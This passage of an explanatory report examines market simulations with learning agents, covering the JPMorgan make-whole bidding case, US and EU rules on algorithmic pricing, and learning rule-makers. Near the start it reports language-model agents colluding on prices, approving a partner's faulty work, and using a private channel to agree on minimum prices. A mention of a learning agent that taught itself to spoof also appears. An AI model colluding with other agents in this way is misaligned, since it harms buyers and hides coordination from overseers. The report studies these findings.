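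Cahyono's explanation is that each agent had learned to treat a summary as enough evidence, a belief about the task that does not depend on the partner. When Cahyono repaired the channel so that complete logs fitted, and gave one agent faulty work to submit, its partner accepted the work in only 2 of 135 cases, so the agents were not simply repeating their earlier behaviour.

The memory results suggest that what the agents learned was held in the text they could read. In a small test with GPT-6-Luna, agents that could see only the last five episodes stopped colluding once they could no longer see the rewarded episodes. These agents do learn from reward, but they do so in a handful of episodes and store the result as a record from which they can draw a general lesson, whereas a Q-learning agent stores a value for one price in one situation.

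Trial-and-error learning over thousands of rounds poorly describes language models that set prices. Their first prices come from training, their later ones depend on instructions and notes, and a few rewards can establish a lasting pattern of behavior. Forecasts from Q-learning also can't simply be extended to markets that contain both language models and Q-learning agents. Cahyono cites work by Keppo and others in which language models of different sizes sustained collusion with each other but not with Q-learning agents.

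The finding about lasting habits has not yet passed a proper test in a market. Cahyono tested it with GPT-6-Luna in the logit duopoly, using the prompts of Fish and colleagues. In three of five markets, both sellers ended up charging prices in a range around the monopoly price, which Cahyono counted as collusion. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price. Cahyono then replaced one seller in each of the three colluding markets with a fresh copy of the model and ran ten more rounds. Prices were in the collusive range in only 9 of those 30 rounds, compared with all 30 when both original sellers stayed. But the new sellers opened near the highest price they had been told about, which was above the monopoly price, so replacing a colluding seller raised prices.

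## What do these models leave out about rules that people make?

In a Markov game, market rules are functions that a computer runs, while real market rules are texts that people have to interpret, enforce and sometimes rewrite. A simulation could therefore be wrong about the market even if its traders behaved exactly like real ones.

The functions have several properties that such texts lack:

- They return a result for every combination of actions, so no case is unforeseen.
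- They return only one result, or one set of probabilities, so nobody can dispute it.
- They take effect immediately and every time.
- They stay the same until the modeller changes them.
- Agents cannot break them, because the list of actions contains only permitted ones.

In a simulated duopoly of power generators where no bid may exceed 100, a generator cannot bid 120. A real one could report a false breakdown to make power scarce, ask the regulator for an exemption because fuel has become expensive, or challenge the cap in court. Any of these could change its profit, but the model leaves them out because its generators can only bid.

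### Rules on paper and rules in use

The economist Douglass North, in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), called institutions the rules of the game in a society and divided them into formal rules, informal norms and the enforcement of both. Two countries can adopt similar constitutions and get very different economies because their norms and enforcement differ. North also argued that organisations invest in changing the rules when that pays better than working within them.

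Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation, distinguished rules in form, which exist on paper, from rules in use, which people follow and enforce. She also divided rules into levels. Operational rules govern daily choices, such as how much water a farmer may take. Second-level rules determine who may change the operational rules, and third-level rules determine who may change the second-level ones. A market simulator usually contains only operational rules, and its rules in form are the same as its rules in use.

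Leonid Hurwicz helped found mechanism design, the theory of choosing rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. In his lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), he contrasted the game that a designer wants people to play with the true game, which includes illegal moves. The design works only if people in the true game still behave as intended. Enforcers also play the true game, so the designer has to explain why they would do their job.

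Avner Greif and Christopher Kingston's *Institutions: Rules or Equilibria?* (2011) compares two approaches to institutions. One treats them as rules that somebody sets and enforces, and the other as equilibria, in which a rule matters only because people expect others to follow it or to punish anyone who doesn't. Market simulators mix the two. The written rules are in the code and the agents can't change them, but an unwritten custom such as "don't undercut" can emerge from the agents' behaviour. The models are therefore better suited to studying customs than laws, although people mostly use them to test written rules.

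In *The Economist as Engineer* (2002), Alvin Roth compared market design to building bridges. The simple physics is essential, but a bridge may fail because of metal fatigue or the soil, which engineers study with experiments and computation. Auctions have similar complications. In a US spectrum auction in 1996–97, the phone company U.S. West was competing with a smaller firm, McLeod, for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. U.S. West bid $313,378 for an Iowa licence that McLeod had been winning, using the last three digits to refer to the Rochester lot. McLeod then stopped bidding for Rochester, according to Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz's *Collusive Bidding* (2000). A simulator that rounded bids to the nearest thousand dollars would have removed those digits.

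### JPMorgan and the make-whole payments

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity markets in the United States. In 2013 it settled with a JPMorgan subsidiary that had bid the output of gas-fired plants into the California and Midwest markets. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes twelve bidding strategies used between September 2010 and November 2012.

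The rule behind most of them had a sensible purpose, which was to make plants willing to be available. When the California operator schedules a plant whose market revenue turns out too low to cover its bid, it pays the plant the difference, called a make-whole payment. But the payment was based on the plant's bid rather than its cost, and the bid for a plant's minimum output could be up to twice the estimated cost.

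One of JPMorgan's plants cost about $45 per megawatt-hour to run, while the day-ahead price averaged $30 to $35. JPMorgan asked $8,199 for the plant's first 91 megawatt-hours, or about $90 each. For everything above that, it bid −$30 per megawatt-hour, offering to pay the operator to take the power. If the plant's full output were 200 megawatt-hours, the average bid would be about $25, so the plant would look cheaper than the market.

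Once the operator had scheduled the plant, JPMorgan bought back the upper part of the output in the next day's real-time market, and the plant often ran at its minimum. Under the payment formula, JPMorgan then received its full bid for the minimum output as well as market revenue for the same power. On 22 September 2010, one plant earned $71,962 at market prices and cost $106,567 to run. It also received $159,987 in make-whole payments, which turned a loss of $34,605 into a profit of $125,382.

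A learning agent could plausibly find this strategy. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that JPMorgan tested bids, studied how the market software responded and could then usually predict the result, which is close to trial-and-error learning. But the simulator would have to contain the operator's actual formula. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013), the operator had implemented its formula for make-whole payments through a business practice, and discovered a flaw in it in 2011. A modeller who wrote a formula from the rule's purpose, which was to let plants recover their costs, would not have included the flaw.

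Other strategies would have required more than an accurate formula.

| What JPMorgan did | What a simulator would need |
|---|---|
| Bid −$30 for the last hours of one day and $999 for the first two hours of the next. The plant could not stop at once, so the operator paid $999 for power worth about $12. | Consecutive days, linked by the plant's physical state |
| Sold grid-balancing services for $1, then bid $999 for energy, which sent the plant down to an output too low to provide them. Staff ordered it back up and paid $999. | Dispatchers who give orders outside the auction |
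| Told the Midwest operator that a plant had to run for at least 20 hours, when the true figure was 4. | Bidders who can misreport facts about their plants |

In the last case, a person at the Midwest operator overrode the software. Without the override, the strategy would have earned about $2.5 million in make-whole payments for $123,000 worth of gas.

The false running time also violated a specific provision of the Midwest market's rules. Husch Blackwell's *Another Shoe Drops as FERC Settles JP Morgan Investigation* notes that this was the only known violation of a tariff (the operator's rulebook) that FERC's staff cited. Another law firm's commentary, JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, says the bids appeared consistent with the California rules. FERC's case rested on a general ban on fraud and deceit in electricity sales, which the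 commission deliberately left open-ended because "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive".

A Markov game cannot represent a ban that depends on intent. Suppose two plants both bid −$30 for the last hours of the day. One wants to keep running overnight because restarting is expensive, and the other wants to trigger a make-whole payment. The state and the actions are the same, so the reward function must give both plants the same reward. Under the ban, only the second may have broken the law. In the JPMorgan case, FERC's evidence of purpose included internal presentations that highlighted the payments. JPMorgan's staff had also not mentioned the payments when the California market monitor asked them to explain the bids.

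If the bidder were a learning program, there might be no such presentation, and a regulator would have to examine what the program's owners knew and when. The Q-learning agent that learned to spoof without instructions raises the same difficulty.

The rules also changed in response to the bidding while it was still going on, whereas the Lucas critique concerns how behaviour responds to rules. In 2011 and 2012 the two operators made five urgent requests to change their tariffs in response to JPMorgan's bids. FERC approved all five, effective from the filing date or another early date. JPMorgan began ten of the twelve strategies while FERC's staff were already investigating.

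JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in alleged unjust profits. FERC's staff based the sanction partly on the involvement of senior people, the company's size and its failure to report itself, none of which are features of a bid. A company that expected to gain $125 million, but to return it and pay the penalty if caught, would break even if the chance of being caught were about 30%.

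JPMorgan admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations, so no court decided whether the bids were fraudulent. In the *Letter to FERC from Senators Markey and Warren* (2013), the two US senators urged FERC to be as open as possible about its settlements, effectively asking Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardians.

### High prices without an agreement

The silent pricing programs described earlier raise a different legal problem. A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, requires an agreement between at least two parties. US courts have long allowed firms to watch and follow each other's prices, as long as each firm decides for itself.

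Economists and courts therefore classify some cases in opposite ways. Two programs that keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts are colluding in Harrington's sense and would fail a regret audit, but their owners have probably not made an agreement. Two managers who agree to raise prices and then cheat on each other have broken the law even if prices stay competitive, and they could pass the same audit.

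In the best-known US case, the government alleged an agreement based on contracts between landlords and RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the allegation that landlords who licensed the software agreed to share private data with RealPage and to use a product designed to align their prices. The complaint also alleges that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings.

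In May 2026, a judge approved a settlement (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*) that changes how RealPage's software works. The software generally may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. Any private data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old and can't come from active leases. Any limits on rent changes must be the same for increases and decreases.

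These terms are easy to simulate. Suppose a landlord's most profitable rent alternates each month between 2,000 and 1,900, and the software lets rents rise freely but fall by at most 2% a month. The rent then alternates between 2,000 and 1,960, so tenants pay 1,980 on average instead of 1,950. The modeller can remove the limit and compare the rents.

The simulator can't provide the settlement's 12-month figure. US agencies used to consider competitors' data fairly safe if it was at least three months old, aggregated and anonymous, but they withdrew that policy in 2023. Hogan Lovells' *Proposed DOJ Settlement Provides Guidance on Use of Competitive Information* contrasts the old policy with the settlement. The practical advice a lawyer would give a landlord changed between the two, even though the wording of the Sherman Act stayed the same.

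The settlement did not end the dispute either. RealPage welcomed "the clarity and stability we have long sought" (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*), but a group of states maintains that the federal deal does not affect their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A federal court in Tennessee approved separate settlements with renters in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

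### New laws on pricing software

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, amended the state's antitrust law to cover any "common pricing algorithm". Lathrop GPM's *California Amends Cartwright Act to Prohibit Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes the definition as any methodology "used by two or more persons" that uses competitor data to influence a price. Two sellers who each run the same published Q-learning algorithm, with the rival's last price as an input, might meet that definition. But a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) doubts that the law prohibits much conduct that was previously legal.

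AB 325 may matter more for its effect on lawsuits than for the conduct it prohibits, which is almost the same as before. According to a California legislative analysis, a plausible complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This makes it easier for a plaintiff to get past the first stage of a case. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the lower standard applies in federal courts.

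New York's rent law, in force since 15 December 2025, targets software that performs a "coordinating function". Such software must collect prices or other rental data from two or more landlords and process them by computer, according to HSF Kramer's *New York’s Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025). It must also recommend rents or other terms. Tools that use only one landlord's data are generally outside the law, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025).

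The definition's wording on prices isn't limited to private data, so it might cover a program that looks up rivals' advertised rents. If so, a New York landlord would take a legal risk by using the last pair of prices, which is the state in Calvano and colleagues' simulation. Those prices would be an ordinary input for most other sellers.

On 29 September 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked New York from enforcing the provision that bars landlords from setting rents on the basis of such recommendations. Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and found that the provision probably did not meet the constitutional test for restricting it. The judge called it a "close call". Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that New York asked the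 court to reconsider and that RealPage opposed the request. No simulation of rental prices would have included the constitutional protection of speech on which the judge based this decision.

Firms can break European competition law without an explicit agreement, because Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation. Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* describes the *Eturas* case, in which a shared booking system capped the discounts that travel agencies could offer. The court held that agencies could be liable if they knew of the cap and neither publicly distanced themselves from it nor reported it. In a simulated market, the same inaction would only mean that an agency kept its price unchanged.

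The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) also cover algorithms. Simmons & Simmons' *What’s in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* summarises the position that "collusion by code" on prices is typically a cartel. Feeding public data to pricing software is lawful, as the law firm Mills & Reeve notes, but pooling competitors' sensitive data in one company's tool may not be. EU courts also allow firms to adapt to what they observe their rivals doing, provided the firms have no direct or indirect contact with each other.

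| Rules | What a violation requires | Two sellers whose separate programs learned high prices from public data |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, section 1 | An agreement | Probably lawful |
| California, AB 325 | A common algorithm, plus conspiracy or coercion | Probably lawful |
| New York's rent law | Software that processes several landlords' data and recommends terms | Possibly unlawful for landlords, but a judge has blocked part of the law |
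| EU, Article 101 | An agreement or concerted practice | Probably lawful without contact between the sellers |

A modeller who wants to test "the rule against algorithmic collusion" has to choose one of several rules and then decide what that rule means.

### Can a modeller add the missing parts?

Enforcement looks like the easiest to add. In the logit market, charging the monopoly price instead of the Nash price earns each seller an extra 0.115 per round. Suppose that in each round a regulator has a probability q of catching the sellers. If it does, it fines each of them F in the next round, and they charge the Nash price from then on. High prices are then worthwhile only if

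F < 0.115/(δq)

With a 1% chance of detection and a discount factor of 0.95, the fine needed to deter the sellers has to exceed about 12, which is 105 rounds of extra profit.

Delay is harder to represent. FERC's penalty came almost three years after JPMorgan's first bids. A company that discounts money at 5% a year would still give a fine three years away about 86% of its full weight, but a learning agent that bids once a day with a discount factor of 0.95 would give a fine 1,000 days away practically none. A discount factor close enough to 1 would fix this, but Q-learning works badly with such values. The agent would also count the fine against whatever it bid on the day the fine arrived.

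The modeller can avoid both problems by subtracting the expected fine as soon as an agent makes an illegal bid. But the modeller must then specify which bids are illegal, which was the main question in the JPMorgan case.

A simulator could model the interpretation of a rule as chance. It might treat a doubtful bid as illegal half the time, and a state variable could record how courts had decided earlier cases. This captures the uncertainty, but the modeler still needs a basis for the probability, which the parties' lawyers work to change.

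The wording of a rule can also affect behaviour separately from its penalty. In Cahyono's code-checking experiment, the same penalty was far more effective against GPT-6-Luna agents when a message named the violation. A Q-learning agent would learn the same thing with or without the message. A simulation with language models could include the text of a rule, but the modeller would still need evidence that the models interpret it as real firms and judges do.

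A model in which the rules can change needs a state variable for the version in force and probabilities of moving between versions. This works if the modeller can list the versions in advance, as with a price cap that may be 60, 80 or 100. It works less well for make-whole payments, because the operators wrote each correction in response to a strategy they had not foreseen. The modeller can also make the rule-maker a player that chooses from such a list, but then has to write the list and decide what the rule-maker wants.

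The firms can influence those probabilities by lobbying. In the generator duopoly, cutting the price cap from 100 to 60 reduces the generators' combined profit from 5,600 to 2,800 per round, so together they would pay up to 2,800 per round to prevent the cut. Buyers would gain the same amount, but 100,000 households would gain only 0.028 each and have little reason to organise. A modeller could add lobbying as an action with a cost, but would have to guess how much influence the money buys, and that guess would largely determine the result.

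Conduct outside the market is the hardest to add in general, because a modeller can only add actions that somebody has already thought of. Any single example is easy to add. Anthropic's agents received a private channel and used it to agree on minimum prices. Seminars for competing landlords, false reports of running times and lawsuits over free speech could also be added as actions.

### When does the omission change the answer?

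Modellers can fairly reply that every model leaves things out. Cournot's model of competition omits lawyers, but it still helps explain why prices tend to fall as more firms compete. Adding courts and lobbyists to every simulation would also add many settings that nobody can measure.

The omission does little harm when software applies the rule and nobody gains by disputing it. An exchange's computer rejects any quote that is not a multiple of the tick size, so the two-tick margin that tied sellers can keep does not depend on the courts. The omission also does little harm when comparing two auction formats over a few months, if the bidders cannot communicate and have no realistic chance of changing the format.

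The best choice of rule can change when one rule is easier to evade than another. Suppose a regulator is choosing between a price cap of 60 and a cap of 75 in the generator duopoly, and the price without either would be 100. In a simulator with perfect enforcement, the cap of 60 is better for buyers. If the generators find a way around that cap half the time, buyers pay 80 on average, which is worse than a cap of 75 that always holds. The lower cap is better only if it holds more than 62.5% of the time, and the simulator cannot show how often it would hold.

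A simulator that runs until its agents settle may also reach an outcome that a real market would not, because the rule would change first. JPMorgan's first strategy ran for about six months before the operator asked to change the rule. An agent that bids once a day would have about 200 rounds to learn in that time, while the informed traders of Dou and colleagues needed at least 20 million.

In October 2010, JPMorgan's own staff made a forecast of this kind, projecting a profit of $1.5 billion to $2 billion through 2018. They assumed the new bidding strategy would work for all the California plants until then. Five months later, the operator asked FERC to change the rule.

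## Can the rule-maker be modelled as one more learning agent?

The operators in the JPMorgan case rewrote their rules in response to the company's bids. A model with fixed rules cannot produce such a response, so some researchers add a learning agent whose actions are the rules. This outer agent, the designer, sets a rule such as a price cap, a tax rate or the shape of a demand curve. The inner agents learn to profit from trading under that rule, and the designer's reward is a measure of social welfare.

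Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, write the problem as

maximise J(θ, π*(θ)) over the permitted rules θ

where J is the designer's objective and π*(θ) is the behaviour that participants settle into under the rules θ. They add a condition that no person may end up worse off than a reference level, such as what that person gets in the existing market. Nobody has a general formula for π*(θ), so the simulator has to find it by letting the agents learn.

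### Choosing a price cap

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues call their version adversarial market design and test it on a price cap. As in their bidding experiments, buyers will pay 500 − 2Q for the last of Q units and each unit costs 40 to produce, but here firms choose only quantities. The designer weights consumers' gains by α and producers' gains by 1 − α.

With one firm, the right cap is easy to work out by hand. Without a cap, the firm sells 115 units at 270. Under a cap c below 270, it sells everything buyers want at that price, which is (500 − c)/2 units, because holding back no longer raises the price. Consumers then gain (500 − c)²/4 and the firm earns (c − 40)(500 − c)/2. For α below one half, the weighted sum is highest at

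c = (540 − 1040α)/(2 − 3α)

For α of one half or more, the best cap is just above the cost of 40.

| Weight on consumers (α) | Best cap | Units sold | Consumers' gain | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270, which changes nothing | 115 | 13,225 | 26,450 |
| 0.25 | 224 | 138 | 19,044 | 25,392 |
| 0.4 | 155 | 172.5 | 29,756 | 19,838 |
| 0.5 to 1 | just above 40 | 230 | 52,900 | almost 0 |

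The best cap could be anywhere from 40 to 270, depending on a weight that the designer does not learn and that producers and consumers would argue about.

The cap has less effect when there are more firms. Without a cap, the price is 155 with three firms and about 117 with five. A cap can't raise the price, so with three firms every cap above 155 gives the same result.

### The designer's moving target

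The designer faces non-stationarity too, because the value of a rule depends on how far the firms have adapted to it. For example, if the single firm has learned to sell 115 units and a designer who weighs the firm's and the buyers' gains equally tries a price cap of 50, the firm at first still sells 115 units. The cap then only moves money from the firm to the buyers, and total gains stay at 39,675. Total gains rise to 52,875 once the firm has learned to sell 225 units, so a designer that scored the cap on the first few rounds would wrongly conclude that it was useless.

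The firm has the same problem in reverse, since each new cap changes its profit function.

Retraining the firms from scratch under every rule would avoid this, but it is slow. The model in *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* takes about 20 hours a run. At that speed, trying 1,000 rules one after another would take more than two years. Most learning designers therefore train alongside the participants.

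### Who moves first

A regulator usually announces a cap before firms decide how much to sell. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and followers respond to it. In the experiment by Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues, however, the designer and the firms acted at the same time, and the firms did not observe the cap.

This changes what the designer learns. Suppose the designer cares only about consumers, the cap is 50 and the firm sells 225 units. If output stayed at 225, cutting the cap to 40 would save buyers 2,250, and cutting it to 0 would save them 11,250. But a firm that expects a cap below 40 sells nothing. If the cap can go below cost, the simultaneous game has no equilibrium in which the firm sells anything when α is above one half.

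When α is below one half, the designer favours producers, and every cap from 40 to 270 is part of an equilibrium. At each of these caps, the firm sells exactly what buyers want at that price. With output fixed, raising the cap leaves the price unchanged, and lowering it takes money from the producers. Training could therefore stop at any of these caps, although only one is best.

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues trained designers with five values of α and one, three or five firms. As theory predicts, the price was high when the designer favoured producers and fell towards cost as the weight on consumers rose. The results also varied a lot between settings, perhaps partly because there are many equilibria. The published results include the final cap and price but not the quantity sold, so they do not show whether sales fell at the low prices.

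The researchers suggest letting the firms see the cap, so that each firm can learn how much to produce under each cap instead of learning one quantity overall. When the designer tries a lower cap, the firms change their output in the same round, and the designer learns how the cap affects supply.

Evans and colleagues model the rule-maker as a learning agent in ADAGE, their two-layer system. The rule-maker is the outer agent and moves first. Training updates one agent at a time while the others keep their latest strategies. The researchers aim for an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium but do not prove that training reaches one.

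### Mistakes by the firms become mistakes in the rule

Suppose the designer moves first and the firm sees the cap, but the firm's training ends while it could still earn G more per round because it sells too little. Each unit it holds back costs it c − 40 in profit, so it holds back G/(c − 40) units. When the cap is just above cost, c − 40 is small, so even a small G means a large loss of output.

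The designer can reduce this loss by raising the cap. Total gains are highest at a cap of 40 + √(2G), while consumers' gains are highest at a lower one. (Both calculations assume that the buyers who value the power most get it when there isn't enough.)

| Profit the firm misses per round (G) | Best cap for total gains | Best cap for consumers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | just above 40 | just above 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 43 |
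| 200 | 60 | 47 |
| 450 | 70 | 52 |

A miss of 450 is only 1.7% of the firm's profit without a cap. In the test with ten trained generators described earlier, the largest gap was 1.27%, so errors of about this size are realistic even after training that looks successful.

If a regulator adopted the cap of 70 and the real firm made no such mistake, the firm would sell 215 units. Total gains would be 0.4% below their maximum, but consumers would get 13% less than under a cap at cost. The two welfare measures lead to quite different caps unless the firm has learned perfectly, in which case they lead to the same one.

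### Taxes set by a learning planner

The best-known attempt to model the rule-maker as a learning agent concerns taxes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates four or ten agents with different skills who collect materials, trade and build houses in a small two-dimensional world. Work lowers their utility. A learning planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten simulated years, and the agents receive equal shares of the revenue. The planner observes the agents' trades but not their skills.

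The agents first need to practise under taxes the planner may not currently be using. The researchers therefore phase in the disutility of work and then the taxes, which are highly random at the start. By the time the planner begins to optimise, the agents can respond to a tax schedule. The planner and agents then keep adapting gradually.

In a simpler economy with only one decision per agent, the learned taxes closely matched economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal there. In one version of the larger world, the planner beat that formula by 8% on a welfare measure that gives low earners more weight, and by 12% on the product of equality and productivity.

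The planner did this even though the agents learned to reduce their tax bills. Suppose the tax is 10% on the first 100 of yearly income and 50% above that. An agent that earns 200 from selling houses in one year pays 60, while one that spreads the same income evenly over two years pays 20 in total. A planner that trains against such agents has to account for them moving income between years, which a calculation from fixed incomes would leave out.

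The Saez formula assumes a static economy without trade, so beating it in a changing one is a modest achievement. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), does not endorse its learned policies for policymaking either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that two-level training is unstable, and that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen welfare measure and on the assumption that people can respond only through the modelled actions. Real taxpayers can also move abroad or hide income.

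Evans and colleagues also let their outer agent choose taxes, in a simulator with households, firms and banks. Welfare rose well above its level without taxes, which is an easier benchmark than the Saez formula. In a separate trading game, the outer agent searched for a Tobin tax, a small charge on each trade, that would reduce price swings. The settings it found agreed with those found by hand in earlier studies.

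### Designing electricity markets

Levy, Segev and colleagues (2026) model the grid operator as a learning agent in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets*. The operator plans the next day's power production and sets prices for a battery owner, who can buy, store and sell power. The researchers train the two in turn, starting with the operator, and do not claim that the two reach a Nash equilibrium.

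The results are mixed. The baseline was an operator that scheduled the average predicted demand. With no battery in the market, an operator that learned its own schedule needed more reserve power than the baseline, and reserve power comes from expensive and polluting plants. The baseline was hard to beat because demand in the simulation differed from its average by only a fraction of a percent.

Adding a battery made the choice of pricing rule matter. When the price per unit rose with the amount bought, reserve use fell but total demand increased. A simpler linear price had the opposite effects. The trade-off remained when the battery owner also learned, so the better pricing rule depends on whether the operator cares more about reserve use or total demand.

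This outer agent could be a fairly realistic model of an operator, which might use a program to set prices every half hour, but a legislature would not choose a tax code that way.

In *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets*, the generating companies learn, but people still design the market rules. The researchers compare four sets of rules, each with 8, 16 or 32 companies. The rules include contracts for difference, which guarantee a new renewable plant a fixed price, and capacity markets. A capacity market pays plants for being available, and in return they protect consumers from very high prices.

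| Market design | Emissions by 2040 | Power shortages |
|---|---|---|
| Energy sales only | No significant cut | Frequent, especially with few companies |
| With contracts for difference | Substantial cut | Less frequent |
| With a capacity market | Substantial cut | None |
| With both | Substantial cut | None |

A learning designer might not pick a capacity market. The simulated one had no shortages, whereas real capacity markets usually aim for three to four hours of expected shortage a year, which suggests that it bought more capacity than was efficient. Investors also earned average returns of 10% to 17%, although the model's discount rate was 8%. The researchers suggest that limited competition or implicit collusion in the learning process could be among the reasons. A designer trained against these companies would adapt its rules to such behaviour, whether or not real companies behave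 that way.

The researchers leave a learning regulator to future work. It would control price caps, carbon prices and the targets for the auctions.

### Does this find the best market?

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues say that their framework allows automated selection of "the optimal market from any set of markets". They support this with the convergence theorem, which covers the agents' estimates but not their choices. In *How to Use Reinforcement Learning to Facilitate Future Electricity Market Design?*, Zhu, Bu and colleagues (2023) go further. They list open questions of market design, such as price limits, the length of trading periods and whether prices should differ by location, and propose using simulation to pick the best combination of answers. They say that learning agents make complete consistency with the real market possible.

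The search can fail even when the firms respond perfectly. With three firms and a starting cap of 400, small adjustments do not change welfare until the cap falls below 155, so a designer that relies on them may never lower it that far. *Learning-Based Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking with Application to Demand-Side Energy Management* (2026) describes a related difficulty in setting electricity tariffs. Each tariff leads to a single response from customers, but the tariff-setter's problem can still have several local optima. The method therefore looks only for stationary points, where small changes bring no improvement, and these may not be the best tariffs.

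The best rule can also change with the participants. Chen and colleagues simulated a market in contracts on whether datasets would be released on time. Tuning all the market's functions together for one objective, instead of each for its own, raised that objective by 79%. The gain came from collecting orders and trading them all at one price instead of trading continuously. This rule turned slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2, but it made no difference when there were no slow traders. When Claude models read the news for the traders, the rule still raised the overall objective in all six simulated markets but no longer protected the slow traders. A designer that maximised only the overall objective would miss such cases, which the condition that nobody ends up worse off is meant to catch.

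The designer's best choice also depends on how bidders learn. In the auctions described earlier, a designer seeking revenue would strongly prefer a second-price auction if bidders learned only from the bids they made. If bidders also learned what bid would have won, the designer would have little reason to prefer either format.

Even a perfect search covers only the options the modeller provides. In the Italian model, outcomes depended more on the auction targets than on the price caps, so a designer that controlled only the caps would have missed most of the possible improvement.

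The objective has the same limit. In the price-cap example, the best cap for consumers is just above 40, but that leaves the firm nothing to pay for its plant. If the plant costs 2,000 per round to finance, the cap has to be at least 49. A designer whose model leaves out that cost would choose a cap at which nobody builds a plant.

A learning designer also never has to persuade a legislature, defend its rule in court or wait for approval, and it can change the rule as often as training requires. Real participants need predictable rules, so Chen and colleagues want a market to change its rules only between contracts, on a public schedule. If a learned rule loses its advantage under these restrictions, they would keep the fixed rule.

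*Deep mechanism design* notes that people often develop unwritten norms to limit their own use of a shared resource. A planner that can choose only taxes and penalties would also miss these norms.

### Testing rules against participants who adapt

The two-level approach improves on testing a rule as if people would behave as they did in the past, the practice Lucas criticised. It can show that firms would evade a cap by selling less, or that people would avoid a tax by shifting income between years. It can also search many versions of a rule that people have already written and show how the best version changes with the welfare measure.

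Much of this benefit is available without a learning designer. In *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) train one bidder across four linked electricity markets, including day-ahead trading and redispatch, while people choose the rules. The bidder learns in stages because a bid in the first market can affect its profit in the last. They then examine how the bidder exploits opportunities such as the inc-dec game.

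A person who sees that strategy can ask why it is profitable and write a rule that was not among the listed options, while an outer agent receives only a lower welfare score and tries another value of its existing parameters.
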